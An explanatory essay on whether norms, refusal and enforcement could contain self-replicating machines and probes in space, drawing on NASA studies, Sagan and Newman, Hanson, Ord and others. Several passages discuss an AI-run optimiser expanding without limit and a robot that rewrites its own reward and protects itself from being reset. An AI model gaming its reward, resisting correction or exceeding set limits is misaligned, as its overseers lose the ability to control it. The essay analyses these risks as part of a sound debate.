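# Can norms and enforcement contain self-replicating machines in space?

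## What self-replicating machines are and what containing them would mean

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or set of machines that makes working copies of itself from materials it finds. A mine, a smelter, a power plant and an assembly shop count as one replicator if together they can build another of each. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have proposed replicators as a cheap way to industrialise the Moon or explore other stars, because the builder pays only for the first one. Self-replication is also a worry because an unbounded replicator, one with no built-in or enforced limit on its numbers or on the resources it takes, could in principle keep copying itself until it had used up a solar system. If its copies could reach other stars, it could fill much of a galaxy.

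### Von Neumann's constructor

The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked what logical organisation a machine would need to reproduce. There were plausible reasons to think no machine could. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation would be simpler than the last. A machine that copies itself also seems to need a complete description of itself, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

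Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress of descriptions by using one description twice, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the mid-century designs, lists three units. A building unit reads an encoded description from a tape and builds whatever machine it specifies, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes these same three units, the copying unit makes a second tape, the building unit makes a second set of units, and the control unit joins the new tape to the new machine and releases it. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copying unit duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it.

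The tape can also describe another device, and then every copy will build that device too. Von Neumann saw that errors are copied the same way. A random change in the description of the builder, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change in the description of the extra device passes to all later generations. A limit on copying would also have to be written on the tape, so any error in it would be passed on too.

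In the informal version of von Neumann's scheme, the machine floats in a "sea" of ready-made parts. His later, rigorous version uses a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and leaves out matter and energy. Most of the engineering work since then has been on machines that could make their own parts from rock.

### The probe and the lunar factory

In 1980 the space researcher Robert Freitas designed a self-replicating spacecraft. The ship, an enlarged version of the fusion-powered Daedalus starship concept, would carry a 433-ton seed factory. On arrival the factory would land, grow to full size and build the next ship, with about 500 years between generations. A replicator that travels between stars and copies itself at each stop is called a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe.

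The same year, the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist. He reasoned that any species capable of building such probes would do so, and that the probes would reach everywhere, yet none are here. The space engineer Ellery (2022) defends that argument in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. He calculates that if each probe makes two copies, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, enough for the whole Galaxy.

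A NASA summer study, also in 1980, produced a much more detailed design for the Moon, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). A 100-ton seed factory lands and makes another 100 tons of its own machinery every year. Paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and haul the soil to a chemical plant, which uses acid to extract metals and other elements. Other machines cast and laser-cut parts, robots assemble them, and a roof of solar cells powers everything.

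The factory's 100-ton mass and one-year replication time were both trial values. The team chose 100 tons partly because rockets could plausibly deliver it (roughly four Apollo payloads) and partly because it lay between Freitas's 433 tons and earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for partly self-replicating factories. The one-year replication time had a similar basis. The factory's replication was also limited. In one growth plan, each unit builds three replicas and then switches to making useful products, which leaves 40 units after three generations.

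The study also quantified closure, the share of its needs that a system can supply itself. A lunar factory can supply more than 90 percent of its materials by digging 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of output. Reaching 100 percent takes 45 kilograms if the design uses only 18 elements, and almost 3,000 if it uses the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that importing the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth, as "vitamins", might be cheaper.

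### How near the technology is

The NASA team proposed a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then assemble other products too, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. Later work has covered parts of this series. In 2002 the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian demonstrated some aspects of self-assembly for a lunar rover. Ellery reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors, which matter because they drive much of a factory's equipment. The group has also identified a way to print neural-network circuitry for the electronics, but has not yet produced a working computer this way.

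That falls well short of a system that can fully copy itself, but Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity, one that may arrive before starflight. He adds that a probe would need an AI system capable enough to run it, and that its builders would have to constrain that AI so that it did no harm.

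In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) objects that the phrase "mines local material" hides most of the difficulty. Processing plants on Earth concentrate ore with the help of gravity, water and air, and an asteroid lacks all of these in usable form. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which have to be made in other furnaces. The few percent that a factory cannot make for itself are the hardest things to make: computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and even wire insulation. An interstellar probe would also have to survive a voyage of tens of thousands of years, when the record for working spacecraft is about fifty. Marinko treats 90 to 96 percent closure as the NASA study's assumption, but the study offered 90 to 95 percent as the economical choice. His point about which parts make up the gap still holds.

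Readers of Centauri Dreams, the spaceflight site that ran the piece, raised objections, some of them valid. One noted that certain meteorites are 3 to 5 percent organic matter, so carbon is not scarce. Others proposed melting metal in a magnetic field, which would avoid the need for a lined crucible. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, concedes the first point and accepts the second for nickel-iron that is already metallic. Extracting metal from oxide still takes a hot, closed vessel with a lining. He accepts a reader's guess that the lining problem needs a decade or two of development. He has no answer for semiconductors, which a reader from industry raised and ranked as the biggest hurdle.

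Another reader suggested starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, so that the factory grows by 1 percent a day and doubles in 70 days. Marinko replied that a factory that makes 99 percent of itself stops when the imported 1 percent runs out. This is important for containment because whoever controls the supply of imported parts can limit the factory's growth. If each 100-ton copy needs one ton of imported chips and bearings, for example, a stock of 50 tons is enough for only 50 copies.

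Several readers pointed out that life replicates without a chip factory. Marinko answers that life replicates slowly and with errors, and most of its offspring don't survive. Marinko adds that engineers who accepted these conditions could no longer predict what their machines would become.

His objection concerns cost and schedule, and he says the machines would not violate the laws of physics. The objection applies most strongly to the small sealed probe and much less to a self-expanding industrial system, meaning mines, power plants and factories that build more of themselves, with or without human workers. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that an industrial nation is already a replicator of this sort, made of people and machines. It remains uncertain how small such a system can be and how far it can do without people and imports.

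### How replicators multiply, and what stops them

If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time T, and all of them keep working, the number after a time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. Take the NASA seed, with T equal to one year. After 10 years there are 2^10 = 1,024 factories weighing about 102,000 tons, and after 20 years there are more than a million factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a comparison from an earlier planning exercise, in which a 100-ton lunar plant that could not replicate would have needed 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. A 100-ton factory that doubled every year would itself weigh a million tons in under 14. (Freitas and Gilbreath write the rule with e in place of 2, as if half-built copies already helped with the work. That gives about 22,000 factories after ten years, so the choice of formula matters.)

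The rule holds only while each new copy can find material, energy and room. Freitas and Gilbreath work out the extreme case of a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures practically all of a star's light. Building one near the Earth's orbit from 100-ton units would take more than 10^19 units, with a total mass of about one Earth. In theory, a single seed could produce that many in only about 64 doublings. No sunlight would then be left to collect, so growth on solar power would end whatever the machines' instructions were. Real growth would presumably slow well before that, as the easily mined ore ran out. Distance would hardly slow growth at this scale, because the edge of the swarm never has to move faster than about 100 metres a second.

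Between the stars, distance takes over. Copies can settle only where they have had time to arrive, and nothing travels faster than light. If the frontier moves outward at a speed V, the region within reach is a sphere of radius Vt, and the number of occupied sites cannot exceed

N = (4/3)πd(Vt)³

where d is the number of usable sites per unit of volume. Ellery puts the local density at about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. At a tenth of the speed of light, the frontier is 100 light-years out after 1,000 years and encloses roughly 17,000 stars. After 2,000 years it encloses 134,000, which is eight times as many for twice the time. Yearly doubling over the first 1,000 years would have called for 2^1000 machines, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. What happens instead is that the probes in the interior run out of new places to go, and only those near the edge still have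 somewhere to expand.

Delay does the most harm at the start. Inside a solar system, each doubling time of delay doubles the number of machines to contain. Between stars the growth is slower, but a pursuer faces the same speed limit as the probes.

### Accident, malice and obedience

Loss of control means replication that no longer follows the builders' instructions. Ellery thinks designers can prevent it. He argues that a replicator would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs to exceed its programming, and that engineers can withhold those abilities by storing the control system in read-only form. Read-only storage alone does not prevent a copying error from disabling a stop instruction, because such an error requires no redesign. Ellery guards against errors with redundant copies of the program, error-correcting codes and a counter that caps the number of generations.

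None of this helps if someone releases an unbounded replicator on purpose. Ellery describes one motive for doing so. Civilisations that don't know each other's intentions and expect to meet only once face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. On that reasoning, it looks rational to destroy any other civilisation on contact, which is called the "Berserker" strategy. Error correction would then help the attacker, because it preserves a hostile program as faithfully as a harmless one.

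The remaining danger is that a system may expand without limit because its builders told it to, without any fault or hostility. Ellery cites an estimate that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies means the loss of about 10^14 potential human lives. A system built to minimise that loss would have no reason to stop at any particular star. This is runaway optimisation, the pursuit of one objective without limit, so that ever more matter and energy go to it. A self-expanding industrial system that still employed people could behave the same way if nobody set a limit on its growth.

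### Where containment could act

Containment can begin before anyone builds the machine. At this stage it depends largely on norms, which are shared rules that actors follow mostly because they accept them or expect others to follow them. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that prudent civilisations would refuse to build self-replicating probes. Ellery replies that the machines are too useful for fear to deter everyone. Restraint can also mean allowing the machines under conditions. Freitas and Gilbreath retell a story by the physicist Freeman Dyson in which a company invents a solar-powered robot that makes copies of itself from desert rock. After a bitter debate, Congress licenses it on condition that each machine stores a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site is ever abandoned.

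A licence like that has little effect unless somebody checks compliance. Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and preventing or punishing them, and in space it would require some way of knowing what a distant factory is building. Enforcement also requires a rule that covers the case, and an obedient system that expands without limit may not break any law.

Once a replicator is loose, the only remaining option is defensive action, which means capturing, disabling or destroying it. The chance of success depends on the growth rule and on the balance between attack and defence. A situation is defence-dominant when holding a place requires fewer resources than seizing or destroying it, and offence-dominant when the reverse is true. Defence-dominance favours whoever is already there, so it would make it easier for a settled system to keep replicators out, but harder to remove replicators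 that had reached an empty system first.

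## The case that societies would refuse to build unbounded replicators

Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known case for refusal in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They were answering Tipler, who had argued that if aliens existed, their self-replicating probes would already be here. Sagan and Newman replied that no prudent civilisation would build such probes, because a probe might mutate as it copied itself. The mutant might attack the home world, or escape the limit on its reproduction and go on copying until it had turned all the matter in the Galaxy into probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this position "voluntary refrainment". Sagan and Newman also expected advanced societies to destroy any such machines they found.

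A version of the argument appeared a year earlier in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters in Physics Today from March 1982. In it, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford points out that no template copies itself perfectly and that cosmic rays would keep altering the machines. Their goals could drift, they could compete with the home world for raw materials in other systems, or a deranged one could come back and destroy the biosphere.

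### Checking the arithmetic

According to Bertolami (2010), in *Cosmological thinking*, Sagan and Newman calculated that a single probe whose descendants multiplied exponentially could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years.

The number of doublings is not the problem. The Galaxy has a mass of roughly 2 × 10^42 kilograms (most of it dark matter, which no machine could use, but the exponent hardly changes). A 100-ton machine would need about 124 doublings to reach that mass. If the machines were far smaller and there were 10^47 of them, each weighing about a fiftieth of a gram, the count would be

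log₂(10^47) ≈ 156 doublings.

Over two million years, that works out to one doubling every 12,800 years, much slower than the NASA lunar factory's one-year replication time.

Two million years is probably too short a time for replicators to fill the Galaxy, because the speed of the frontier limits how fast they can spread between stars. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so the frontier would have to advance at 5 percent of the speed of light, including all the stops for building. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, takes 1 percent as a conservative cruising speed, and at that speed the crossing alone would last 10 million years. Faster doubling wouldn't shorten it. The earlier estimates that Wiley collects for filling the Galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years. These longer times barely weaken the argument, since the Galaxy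 is about 10 billion years old.

Where the copying stops matters much more. A plan like Tipler's, with one probe for each star, needs about 10^11 machines, or 37 doublings. At 100 tons each, together they would weigh about as much as one asteroid 20 kilometres across. Sagan and Newman's machines keep copying themselves until there is nothing left to convert. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman also assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. Tipler's population was very large but bounded, while theirs was unbounded, so the two sides were partly arguing about different machines.

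The same confusion affects Wiley's reply about mutation. Wiley counts about 100 billion replications in a mission that stops at one probe per star, against some 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime. If probes turned cancerous only as often as cells do, the risk for the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. But converting the Galaxy into 100-ton machines would take about 10^37 copies, or 10^21 times the number of cell divisions in a lifetime. The cancer rate also reflects the body's defences, such as DNA repair and the self-destruction of damaged cells, so the probes would need equivalents that worked at least as well.

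### Prudence, competence and morality

Societies might refuse out of prudence, because the machines may harm the people who build them. In the same set of letters, two Los Alamos scientists, Eric Jones and Barham Smith, asked how anyone could guarantee that the machines "wouldn't turn on us". Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes a 1986 warning by the nanotechnology pioneer K. Eric Drexler that certain kinds of accidents with replicators would be too harmful for humanity to risk. Ellery, interviewed for that article, isn't convinced that a runaway is realistic, and says that a replicator can spread only as far as the available resources allow. That is true, but the replicator could still use up resources that people wanted for something else.

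Safety concerns give societies less reason to refuse replicators as the machines become more reliable. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that governments everywhere will regulate artificial replicators very tightly, and that the US drug regulator would be unlikely to approve, for general use, a medical device that could replicate, evolve or mutate inside the body. According to the same passage, however, there are many technical routes to safe replication. A regulator persuaded of that would have less reason to refuse, so the expected rule is closer to a safety standard than to a ban.

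Even if a mutant harmed nobody, a competent builder would have reason to prevent it. Any agent that sends out copies of itself, whether to conquer or to explore, wants them to keep pursuing its aims, and a probe that does something else is wasted. Wiley argues similarly that an advanced civilisation's probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and should easily recognise harmfully abnormal offspring. Wiley adds that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explored the Galaxy, we shouldn't imagine it of probes either.

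The test is less reassuring than Wiley suggests. The descendants of humans on a voyage of thousands of years might not stick to the original plan. Intelligence helps a probe notice that its copy has different aims, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe's own aims are still the right ones. Still, competence probably has the widest appeal of the three reasons, because an agent can care about it without goodwill towards anyone.

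The moral case for refusal rests on harm to others. As Centauri Dreams summarises Sagan and Newman, the probes would endanger any species they encountered as well as their creators. They might also use up a planetary system before life had appeared there. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, expects a colonising wave of probes to have both positive and negative consequences, and argues that we must take responsibility for what they do. If so, builders could not excuse harm by saying that the probes were only following their programming. But a builder could accept responsibility for a probe and still launch it, so Cooper's principle does not require refusal.

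The physicist Freeman Dyson was harsher, writing in 1964 of a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation". He was condemning the exploitation whether or not anyone controls it. But the phrase is weak support for the idea that societies would abstain, because Centauri Dreams quotes it as a description of something that should be observable, and we could observe it only if some society had not abstained.

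Moral reasons can also favour expansion. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* describes motives collected by the physicist Gregory Matloff. A dying civilisation might want to leave a record of itself. If life were very rare, a spacefaring society might use probes to plant simple organisms in the oceans of sterile worlds. Someone with that aim could think it wrong to refuse to build the probes, and would want them to reach as many such worlds as possible.

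### A forecast of slow, audited replication

Ivliev predicts that advanced societies would refuse the unbounded kind of replicator and build a restrained kind. The forecast is about societies that have reached "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which AI systems can run and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. (Ivliev's rough guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it.) After that, a backup in another star system becomes very cheap. Ivliev writes the condition for building one as

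pV > c

where V is the value a civilisation puts on its own survival and heritage, p is the chance of a catastrophe that would end it if it had no backup, and c is the cost of the backup programme.

Ivliev expects the AI systems that plan a probe programme to treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk. They would choose small probes that hibernate for long periods, avoid disturbing living worlds, and replicate only under local audits and fixed stopping conditions. In the worked example, a civilisation launches one 10-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, to 10,000 targets within 100 light-years. Each successful probe then makes two or three more from local material, and after a few million years there are between a million and a billion sites. Ivliev calls this bounded growth and says the civilisation keeps the authority to shut down every site.

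Even with the low multiplication factor, only the instruction to stop, and audits that check whether the probes have obeyed it, can limit the number of probes. Starting from 10,000 probes, 17 doublings give 1.3 billion, and another ten would give more than a trillion. A central authority could do little at these distances, since a shutdown order takes 50,000 years to reach a site 50,000 light-years away. The audits have to be local, as Ivliev says, so the auditors will themselves be machines produced by many generations of copying.

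The forecast also depends on what the AI systems want. Ivliev accepts this ("Rationality is goal-relative") and assumes goals such as preserving life and knowledge. With those goals, restraint does follow from the arithmetic. Suppose that each site has an independent chance q of being lost. With n sites, the chance of losing all of them is qⁿ, and one more site adds an expected value of

V × qⁿ × (1 − q).

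If q is one half and V is a billion times the cost of a site, no site after the 29th is worth building. Making survival a thousand times more valuable adds only ten more sites. Real disasters are not fully independent, so a careful planner would want more backups, but each one would still be worth less than the one before.

A planner might instead have a goal under which each new site adds as much value as the last, for example because each supports the same number of happy lives. If the first site is worth the resources it takes, so is the billionth, and the planner never reaches a point where it should stop. The planning could be just as careful as in the previous case, and the probes just as obedient.

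### Losing control and growing large

Wiley lists three ways a replicator could become a cancer. A malevolent civilisation could release one deliberately. A civilisation slightly more advanced than ours could recklessly add self-replication to a crude probe. A far more advanced civilisation could build a brilliant probe for benevolent exploration that goes wrong anyway. Wiley sets malice aside because neither side of the debate has it in mind, and thinks Sagan and Newman are picturing the crude probe while Tipler's side pictures the brilliant one. The list leaves out a well-made probe whose builders meant no harm but designed it to keep replicating.

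Competence alone gives a society no reason to refuse to build that machine, because its copies keep the builders' aims. The more reliably they keep those aims, the further the expansion can go.

Some objections to unbounded replicators are prudential. The builders may want the resources later, or the expansion may provoke a neighbour. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, whose 2009 paper Ivliev summarises, proposed that civilisations which expand too quickly may collapse. But builders who control their machines can slow them down when trouble appears, so most of these concerns are reasons to build a reliable off switch more than to keep the population small. The strongest prudential argument against size is that each copy is another chance for an error, which makes an unlimited population harder to control than a limited one. Tipler answered that engineers can make a faulty copy fail as soon as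 it is built, which, if true, would weaken this objection too.

Some people who disliked the machines did not object to expansion across the Galaxy. Jones and Smith, who worried that the machines might turn on us, thought it silly to give the Galaxy to "a swarm of sentient machines" when the same technology could carry human genes. They expected human descendants to fill the Galaxy within 100 million years. Wiley considers the possibility that a civilisation becomes computerised and its members travel on the same ships as the probes, which would make exploration and settlement a single process. Such a society would have to limit its own population to refuse unbounded replication.

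An objection to size as such requires a claim about what the matter in the Galaxy is for, or who else should have some of it. Benford's letter contains such a claim. He expected a far-sighted society to restrain its machines partly to protect its own future interests, and partly to avoid using up the industrial materials and so condemning later life to a low level of development. The second reason applies equally to machines that follow their instructions exactly. In a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, Sergey Popov argues instead that as civilisations hand more of their decisions to AI, the AI would find expansion across the Galaxy unattractive if prestige or romance were the main motive for it.

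Neither argument establishes a limit that everyone would accept. Benford thought a society that launched such machines would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home. At the local stellar density, a sphere with a radius of about 300 parsecs (1,000 light-years) contains some 17 million stars, so even his cautious society might end up with an enormous domain. Popov's argument does not work against someone who wants backups or more lives.

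The best moral argument for a limit seems to be that large-scale consumption is irreversible. A society that waits can still expand later, but it can't restore a planetary system it has used up for whatever might have evolved there. The best reply is that dead rock has no interests, that most of it may never support anyone unless somebody goes there, and that leaving it alone forever is also a choice with drawbacks. Two societies could agree on every safety measure in the design and still disagree about whether to limit consumption.

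### If an optimiser is already in charge

Runaway optimisation is the hardest case for the argument from refusal, although almost everyone has a reason to reject such a system before it exists. People who want the Galaxy settled, studied or left alone would all lose if a machine put every available planet to one use. The builders would lose too, unless its objective included everything they cared about. Prudence and morality are both reasons not to build it, so Sagan and Newman's expectation of refusal looks plausible, provided that the builders recognise what they are making.

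Once the optimiser makes the decisions, its objective determines which of these reasons matter. It would still have prudential reasons, since it can't pursue the objective if something destroys it. It would give great weight to competence, and might audit its copies more strictly than Ivliev's planners would. But it would treat a limit on its growth only as a loss. The moral case for leaving room for others would not influence it unless its builders had included that in the objective. So an optimiser could reject loss of control for its own reasons and still expand without limit.

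Sagan and Newman expected advanced societies to destroy unbounded replicators. If they were right, an optimiser that knew it had such neighbours might accept a limit on its replication to avoid a war. That restraint would last only while the neighbours were strong enough to enforce it.

The other is that the optimiser might defeat itself. A reader of Centauri Dreams posted part of a 2012 essay by David Eubanks about a mining robot that receives an internal reward for the ore it digs. As the robot gets better at redesigning itself, it finds ways to get the reward for less ore, and eventually it writes the reward directly into its own circuits. Such a system might stop trying to expand. But this can happen only if its goal is a signal that it can reach and alter. Even then, builders would be unwise to count on it, because the system would have reason to protect its power supply and stop anyone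 from resetting it, which might take a lot of machinery.

That leaves the decision with the people who choose what to build and how to instruct it, and they will be under commercial pressure. Ellery's editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes self-replicating machines as an inevitable economic development. It adds that preventing a runaway will take several layers of protection, which engineers have yet to explore. Owners have good reason to pay for that protection, since a factory that doesn't follow instructions is worthless to them, but they have much less reason to pay for a limit on a factory that follows instructions and keeps growing.

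## The case that a single exception defeats a norm

Most norms still work when a few people break them. If one fishing boat in a hundred ignores its quota, the stock hardly changes. Self-replicating machines are different because once one offender launches them, they keep making copies of themselves. The result is much the same whether one society launches them or a thousand do, so anyone who relies on societies refusing to launch has to explain why none, anywhere, would ever do it.

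The astrophysicist Michael Hart raised this difficulty in 1975, in a paper on why there are no aliens on Earth. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Hart calculated that a civilisation moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in 650,000 to two million years. An explanation such as "they preferred to stay at home" would therefore have to be true of every civilisation throughout its history. Tipler's self-replicating probes made that even less likely, since the builder has to make only a few machines. Kipping notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) that Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that depend on every civilisation behaving alike.

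Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, assumes that societies will differ unless some mechanism makes them conform. This assumption, which he calls non-exclusiveness, still allows for a universal rule if somebody enforces it. In his "deadly probes" scenario, only one civilisation in 10,000 needs to be paranoid or xenophobic enough to send out machines that destroy the others.

The exception could also come from inside a society that has agreed not to build self-replicating probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that a galactic moratorium assumes that civilisations are unified in purpose, which humanity keeps disproving. Past a certain level of technology, a very small number of people could build an illegal fleet of probes.

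In 2015 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described such people as "griefers", the gamers' word for players who enjoy spoiling the game for others. The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* summarises his scenario. A probe reaches a star, breaks up the planets to build a swarm of solar-powered computers, and uses radio astronomy to search nearby systems for oxygen or artificial signals. The machines then fire powerful lasers at any planet with a technological civilisation. A single launch would be enough to keep the Galaxy free of interplanetary civilisations for as long as the stars shine.

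The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this arrangement would be unstable. Machines that only guard empty space leave much material unused, and sooner or later some of them would try growing quickly in a region they seemed to control. Once some succeeded, the other griefers would have little chance of stopping them. Stross's machines would therefore face the same problem as the societies they destroyed, because one defector could end the arrangement. If Hanson is right, a permanently sterile galaxy is less likely and unlimited growth is more likely.

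### How rare the exception could be

Kipping works out how few exceptions it would take to fill the universe. In his model each galaxy has a small, constant chance of starting an expansion that leaves no room for new observers. The expansion then spreads outwards as a sphere at a fixed speed while space itself stretches. If X is the average number of expansions that would have started in or reached a given galaxy by today, the fraction of galaxies taken over is

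f = 1 − e^(−X).

Suppose the expansions travel at a tenth of the speed of light and can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If about one galaxy in a million, or roughly one star in 10^17, has started one, half the universe is full by now. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough. Filling 99.9 percent of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many starts, because X has to rise from 0.7 to 6.9.

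These numbers don't show that anyone would start an expansion. Several readers of Centauri Dreams made this objection. One asked what return an advanced economy would get from sending one-way probes, and another suggested that no advanced civilisation would ever send them. If the probability of an expansion starting is zero, it stays zero however large the universe is. The one-exception argument needs a probability above zero and enough independent opportunities to make up for how small it is.

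### The arithmetic of many chances

Let p be the chance that one independent star system releases an unbounded replicator in a given century, and let N be the number of such systems. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the chance of a release from five systems is about one in 200,000 per century, which most people would probably accept. With 100 million systems, the average is 100 releases per century, and the chance of a century without one is about 4 in 10^44. To lower the total risk to 1 percent per century, each system would have to reduce its own risk to one in 10 billion. Even then, the chance of at least one release over 7,000 years would be about half.

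JordanStone (2025) bases a forecast on this formula in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, asking whether anything could destroy all of a galactic civilisation that spans hundreds of millions of star systems and lasts for billions of years. The possible dangers include self-replicating machines and more speculative ones such as vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light. JordanStone is certain that such machines are possible and puts the chance that a release would end a galactic civilisation at 75 percent. Dispersal protects against local disasters like asteroids, but JordanStone argues that it increases the risk from dangers that spread by themselves, because each distant system is another actor that might start one. JordanStone concludes that even if the risk from each system is very low, the chance that one of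 these disasters eventually happens is "effectively 100%".

The conclusion is too strong. Ten billion years is 10^8 centuries, so 100 million systems would have 10^16 chances to go wrong. A release is practically certain if p is one in a million, but the total risk is only about one in 10,000 if p is 10^−20. Nobody can measure p, and an extremely small value isn't obviously less plausible than a moderately small one. JordanStone also assumes that no superintelligence travels with the settlers to prevent disasters, and explains in the comments that "probably" in the title means just over 50 percent.

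In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple model of how safety first improves and then declines as a civilisation spreads. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, unless all the planets fail in the same century. With n planets, the risk of total loss per century is approximately

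0.1^n + n × 10^−6.

The risk is about 10 percent with one planet, about 1 percent with two, and lowest with six, at about 7 in a million. Beyond six, another planet adds more danger than it removes, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63 percent. (The formula overcounts at that size, so the last figure comes from the exact calculation.) Ord says that he chose the values arbitrarily, but the curve has a lowest point as long as some disasters stay local while others spread everywhere.

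It is less clear what N should count. Ord thinks it counts independently governed star systems, not people, because a well-governed system can restrain its most irresponsible citizen, whereas nobody can restrain the galaxy's most irresponsible system. Forgan worries about small groups, and if a dozen people can build a probe without their government noticing, N is the number of such groups, which could be far larger than the number of systems. But a settlement that can't build replicators adds nothing to N. Ord's examples include systems that contain only energy-harvesting robots, societies that keep to simple technology, and people who live in virtual worlds from which they can't affect the outside.

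### The fastest spreaders take the frontier

So far the exception has been a matter of chance. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives a reason why exceptions would take over even if most colonists preferred restraint. A colony in his model gathers resources at a star for a while and then launches seeds towards other stars. If it launches S seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to arrive, the average number of new colonies it founds is

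G = S/A.

If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in ten arrives, G is 100. Some of its descendants could leave earlier with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them on the way, and still replace themselves. They would reach the next empty stars before their relatives, and others could then overtake them in the same way. Lineages would keep getting faster until G fell to 1. Each colony would then have one surviving seed on average, and any lineage that went faster would die out.

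This result follows, even if nobody intends it, if colonists' values vary or change, colonies are free to act on those values, the first to reach an empty system gets it, and the process lasts long enough. A colony that keeps a rule against rapid expansion stays behind, so nobody at the frontier follows its rule. Hanson thinks property rights in empty systems would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

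Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Suppose they begin 100 light-years apart, the Locusts travel 10 percent faster, and whoever reaches a system first keeps it. If ships can fly past occupied systems, the Eudaimonians end up with a sphere about 1,050 light-years across, because the Locusts arrive first everywhere outside it. At the local density of stars, that sphere holds roughly 2.4 million systems, and the Locusts can take the rest of the Galaxy.

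The first colonists to reach a system may leave much of its matter unused, though. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His colonists take whatever supports quick growth and move on, so an unbounded replicator that converts all available matter would probably be too slow to lead. It could follow behind and consume what they left. Hanson admits that he has not properly considered such slower waves. If a second wave sets out from the same place at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it reaches less than half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

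Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives competition plenty of time to change them. Long-range ships that cross most of the distance in a single flight would produce few generations, and selection pressures might then favour other strategies. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. This lends considerable support to the view that norms can work, provided that the coordination happens before the race begins.

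### Whether abstainers could enclose the rest

Societies that abstain from expanding could stop the others without trying to. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, bases this argument on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid moves through a porous material. Ships have a maximum range, so a colony can reach only a few neighbouring systems. Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops its own culture. With probability P that culture sends out further colonies, and with probability 1 − P it never does. An abstaining colony still occupies its system, so expanding neighbours can't use it as a stepping stone.

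Landis sets P, the chance that a colony founds further colonies, at one third. He argues that a star has about five neighbours within range, though his worked example uses a cubic grid, where each site has six. The chance that all six neighbours of the first colony abstain, ending the expansion immediately, is (2/3)^6, or about 9 percent. Otherwise the expansion continues along some branches and stops on others. The long-run outcome depends on whether P is above or below a critical value, about 0.31 for a cubic grid. Below it, the expansion always stops inside a shell of abstaining colonies. Well above it, the expansion goes on indefinitely and leaves only small pockets unvisited. Landis's one third is close to the critical value, where both the settled regions and the empty ones are very large.

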